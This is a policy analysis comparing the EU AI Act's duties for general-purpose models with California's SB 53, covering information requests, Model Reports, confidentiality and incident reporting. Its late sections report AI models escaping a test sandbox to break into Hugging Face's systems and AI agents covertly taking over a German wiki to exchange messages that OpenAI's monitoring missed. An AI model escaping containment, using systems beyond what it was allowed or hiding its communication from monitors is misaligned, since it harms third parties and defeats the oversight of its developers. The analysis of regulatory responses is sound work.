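The Commission began to use its new enforcement powers in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Andreas Mätzler for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

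The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, The Star reported. It did not name them, and a spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The requests were a preliminary step that could lead to formal investigations.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had given more detail the week before in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission sent the safety questions to only some developers of the most advanced models because it was already in close contact with others. It asked how the companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. Euractiv's figure of more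 than 30 companies refers to the copyright questions, not the safety questions.

Most system cards touch on these subjects only briefly. For example, the Codex card names its outside testers, but a regulator assessing their work would also need to know what access they had and whether OpenAI acted on their advice. Virkkunen described the topics of the questions but not the questions themselves, so it is unclear how much the companies had to add to what they had published. A complete Model Report should already cover security against theft and evaluators' access. The Commission may therefore have been writing to companies outside the Code, or to signatories whose reports it thought lacked detail.

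Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. An incomplete answer can bring a fine, so a company would take a risk by replying with a link to a system card that answered only part of the request. For signatories, though, technical discussions usually come before any formal request. The European Commission describes such discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the office had already received information from providers before August.

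In October, the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models after the summer's hacks, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, and that the case raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

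The Act is unclear about its duties before a model's release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the "development" of models with systemic risk. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duty to a model's development only if the model later reaches the market. Under the Code, a signatory must track serious incidents throughout a model's life but does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report until release, so a model could escape from a test environment before either its system card or its Model Report was due.

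## Could one document serve both laws, and who could check it?

A company that releases a leading model in both California and the EU would rather write up its safety tests once, but it will probably need separate documents because few companies would publish a full Model Report. The public card and the Model Report draw on much of the same evidence, so a company can prepare them together.

### How much the regimes overlap

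Lawyers disagree about how similar the two laws are, partly because they compare SB 53 with different parts of the AI Act. The law firm Freshfields concludes that companies already following the Act's rules for general-purpose models will be "well-positioned" to meet SB 53's transparency and reporting duties. Haley Fine argues in an opinion piece for the IAPP, *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, that the laws have little else in common.

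Fine's evidence comes largely from the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before these systems go on the market, they must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal requirements. General-purpose models don't need this assessment. Their developers' duties come from Articles 53 and 55, which are much closer to SB 53. Fine also describes California's frontier AI framework as a transparency report, but the two are separate documents.

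Freshfields makes a similar mistake about incidents. Frontier developers report under Article 55 of the AI Act, and the Code gives signatories only five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Freshfields instead compares SB 53's 15-day deadline with the 15 days that the Act allows providers of high-risk systems, and finds the timing similar. Its shorter summary, *Compliance in a Global AI Market*, adds that California's incident duties "mirror, but do not replicate" the EU's. A signatory that relied on the 15-day comparison could report a serious cybersecurity breach ten days late.

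The firm's broader conclusion is better supported. A company with a complete Model Report should have nearly everything for the four risk summaries in California's transparency report. It would still have to publish those summaries, along with practical facts about the model and a full frontier AI framework.

*California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation*, by the law firm Mintz (National Law Review, 2025), contrasts the EU's regulatory submissions with California's law, which it says only requires developers to publish transparency reports. That is roughly right for the main account of a released model, but it omits California's confidential filings on incidents and internal use. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the internal-use filings came from an amendment that removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure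 requirements and had companies send summaries to Cal OES instead.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes both channels correctly in a comparison it updated in July 2026. It slightly overstates SB 53 by saying the law requires large developers to assess and mitigate four kinds of risk. The law holds each company to its own framework, so a company's duties depend largely on what it writes there. The Code says more about how to assess and mitigate risk, and recommends, for example, giving model evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release.

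CSIS finds that governments are converging on how to regulate frontier models but still disagree about which models and risks to cover. It identifies four common measures: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. The claim is weakest for publication, because a signatory of the Code sends its framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where necessary. The two regimes therefore agree more about what companies should do than about who should see the results. CSIS is right that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm, but it dates the start of SB 53 to January 2027, a year too late.

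CSIS attributes the similarities partly to the people involved. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for instance, was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the expert report on AI policy that California Governor Newsom commissioned.

### A layered file

These similarities make it practical for a company to keep one body of evidence, containing its test designs, scores, raw outputs, evaluators' reports and reasons for releasing the model. The company can use this evidence to write an unredacted Model Report for the AI Office and a shorter card for the public. It sends Cal OES separate summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

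OpenAI, for example, could run a test once and describe it in three separate disclosures. Its card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that the model succeeded in 80% of simulated network attacks. California's transparency report would probably need only that result and a plain explanation of how it bears on catastrophic risk. The AI Office would also need the test's methods and the random samples that the Code requires. If OpenAI also used the test to assess the risk from its own staff's use of the model, it would have to summarise that assessment for Cal OES.

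| Material | Public card in California | Model Report in the EU | What the company can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control | Summaries of assessments and results | Full results, methods and random samples | The tests and much of the analysis |
| Tests for harmful manipulation | Not required | Full results, methods and random samples | Results it chooses to publish |
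| Outside evaluation | Extent of evaluators' involvement | Available reports and reasons for choosing the evaluators | Evaluators' names and main findings |
| Protection against theft | Not required in the card, but covered in the public framework | Full description of security measures | A general outline |
| Internal use | Not required; Cal OES receives risk summaries | Description of how people use the model, including to build other models | Evidence, but with a separate analysis for Cal OES |
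| Later changes | New report for a substantially modified model | Updates when the case for accepting the risk weakens, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New test results, but on different timetables |

A company cannot simply copy its conclusions from one document to the other. Suppose tests show a model could run a highly persuasive disinformation campaign during an election. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. Both regimes cover hacking, but a model could fall short of California's high threshold of harm and still pose a systemic risk in the EU.

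The update rules also differ. If someone released a tool that made an existing model much better at hacking, the developer might have to update its Model Report, but SB 53 would not require a new transparency report because the model itself had not changed.

It makes sense for a developer to write the Model Report first and then shorten it into the public system card. Basing both on the same evidence makes contradictions less likely, such as a card that calls a safeguard reliable when the Model Report describes how testers defeated it. The AI Office could find such a contradiction by comparing the two documents. California does not routinely receive the Model Report, so its Attorney General might learn of the contradiction only through an investigation or a whistleblower.

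### Compliance with one law does not count under the other

A company that has filed a Model Report must still comply separately with SB 53. The law's equivalence clause applies only to incident reporting and only to federal rules, so it does not cover the EU Code or excuse a developer from publishing a framework or transparency report. Under the clause, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow those standards instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to follow them.

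The AI Act has no clause that lets compliance with SB 53 replace its own duties for general-purpose models, so a company that does not follow the Code could offer its California documents only as evidence that it meets those duties.

OpenAI asked for much broader recognition in August 2025, the month before SB 53 became law. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), a letter to Governor Newsom, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed the EU Code or a similar framework, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication and that national bodies could run tests that states could not, including those that need sensitive information and national-security expertise.

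Duplicate requirements do burden companies. According to METR, New York and Illinois will require critical safety incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, so a company could face different deadlines for the same event in three states and the EU. Lehane's argument about testing applies less to SB 53, which does not require California to test models. The proposal would also have rewarded a company for signing the Code, even if the company did not follow it. Because the Code lets companies keep the full Model Report confidential, Californians could have lost the public documents that SB 53 now guarantees.

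According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage called OpenAI's professed interest in harmonised rules "very disingenuous" and suspected that the company simply wanted fewer bills. The law Newsom signed did not include the recognition OpenAI had requested.

### Publication and confidentiality

Publication lets outsiders compare a company's claims with its conduct. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because both OpenAI's framework and its system card were public. This matters especially in California, where, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and so depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Journalists in particular would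 have little to examine if the main documents were secret.

The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argues that government bodies should check the claims companies make under SB 53. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they have much of the relevant expertise. The report presents disclosure combined with government checks as a way out of a dilemma, since acting too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. The disclosed evidence would help legislators write better rules later. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify".

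SB 53 does much more to ensure disclosure than verification. It does not require companies to give any state agency the full evidence behind a public card, and it creates no state programme to repeat their tests. CSIS reports that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify the industry's claims, but also that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For now, Americans for Responsible Innovation describes more accurately how the law works.

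The AI Office has stronger powers to check evidence, including the power to evaluate models itself. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to supply that evidence. Publishing a company's development plans and its defences against theft would help competitors and thieves. Companies might also write less candidly if critics could use every admission against them, as happened with the Codex card. The Commission has tried to reduce a similar fear about incidents. It says that reporting one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

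The security argument for secrecy is strongest for details of attacks and defences, and weaker for a company's conclusions. An attacker would learn little from a statement that a model came close to a danger threshold, but the statement could matter a great deal to the public. Commercial secrecy does not justify hiding most such conclusions either, since developers already publish many of them in system cards.

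Private filing also requires the public to trust that the regulator will read the evidence and act on it. In July 2026, the AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even with more staff, a Model Report can be long and technical, and outsiders cannot tell how closely anyone has examined it.

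People outside the AI Office can still prompt it to act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a complaints tool open to any person or company and a separate tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool is probably more useful for checking Model Reports, because most people will never see those reports. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations to the authorities.

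METR explains that Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can protect secrets, for example by having the auditor read them on the developer's premises. It must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. This would let someone outside the company compare a public card with the evidence behind it, but the auditor will check only whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, OpenAI has backed similar ideas in California, including a framework for independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

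### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The public learned of this because the companies chose to announce it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why California's reporting duty did not cover the incident. The duty applies only to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

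The first reason, the absence of injuries, is mostly right, although SB 53's category for deception by a model requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, not an injury. The second reason, the exclusion for evaluations, is doubtful. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. To bring the incident within the law, the Attorney General would still have to show that the models had used deception and not just technical skill.

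A wider reporting duty would not necessarily have informed the public either because, as KQED points out, developers notify the state rather than the public. A system card would not have helped much. OpenAI says the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released, and SB 53 does not require a transparency report before a model is deployed.

The EU's private channel is harder to judge. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained about OpenAI's incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But by 31 July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their incidents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. If OpenAI briefed officials only after its announcement, Benifei's complaint applies to the Commission too. If it briefed them earlier,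 the confidential channel worked but left a leading member of Parliament uninformed.

OpenAI may also have had no clear duty to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the hack mainly on a research model it had never released. That argument would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already available in the EU. It also fits poorly with Article 55's reference to risks from a model's development.

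The same article describes a case in which OpenAI did file a report. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers found the activity, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. A Commission spokesman confirmed the report had arrived but would not say when, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had filed it "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

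On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53, a year after asking California to accept other frameworks in its place. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

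This definition would fit the Hugging Face hack but probably not the wiki takeover, in which the agents stole nothing. Monitoring would help a company discover an incident, but the public would learn of it only if the amended law also required disclosure.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the changes could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI (2025) had made a similar point in a post about its letter to Newsom, which opposed state rules that might burden start-ups: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

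The strength of this criticism depends on which companies an amendment would cover. An amendment limited to companies with more than $500 million in revenue would exempt most start-ups, but one that covered every developer above the computing threshold could impose a substantial new expense on a small company training a very large model. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.
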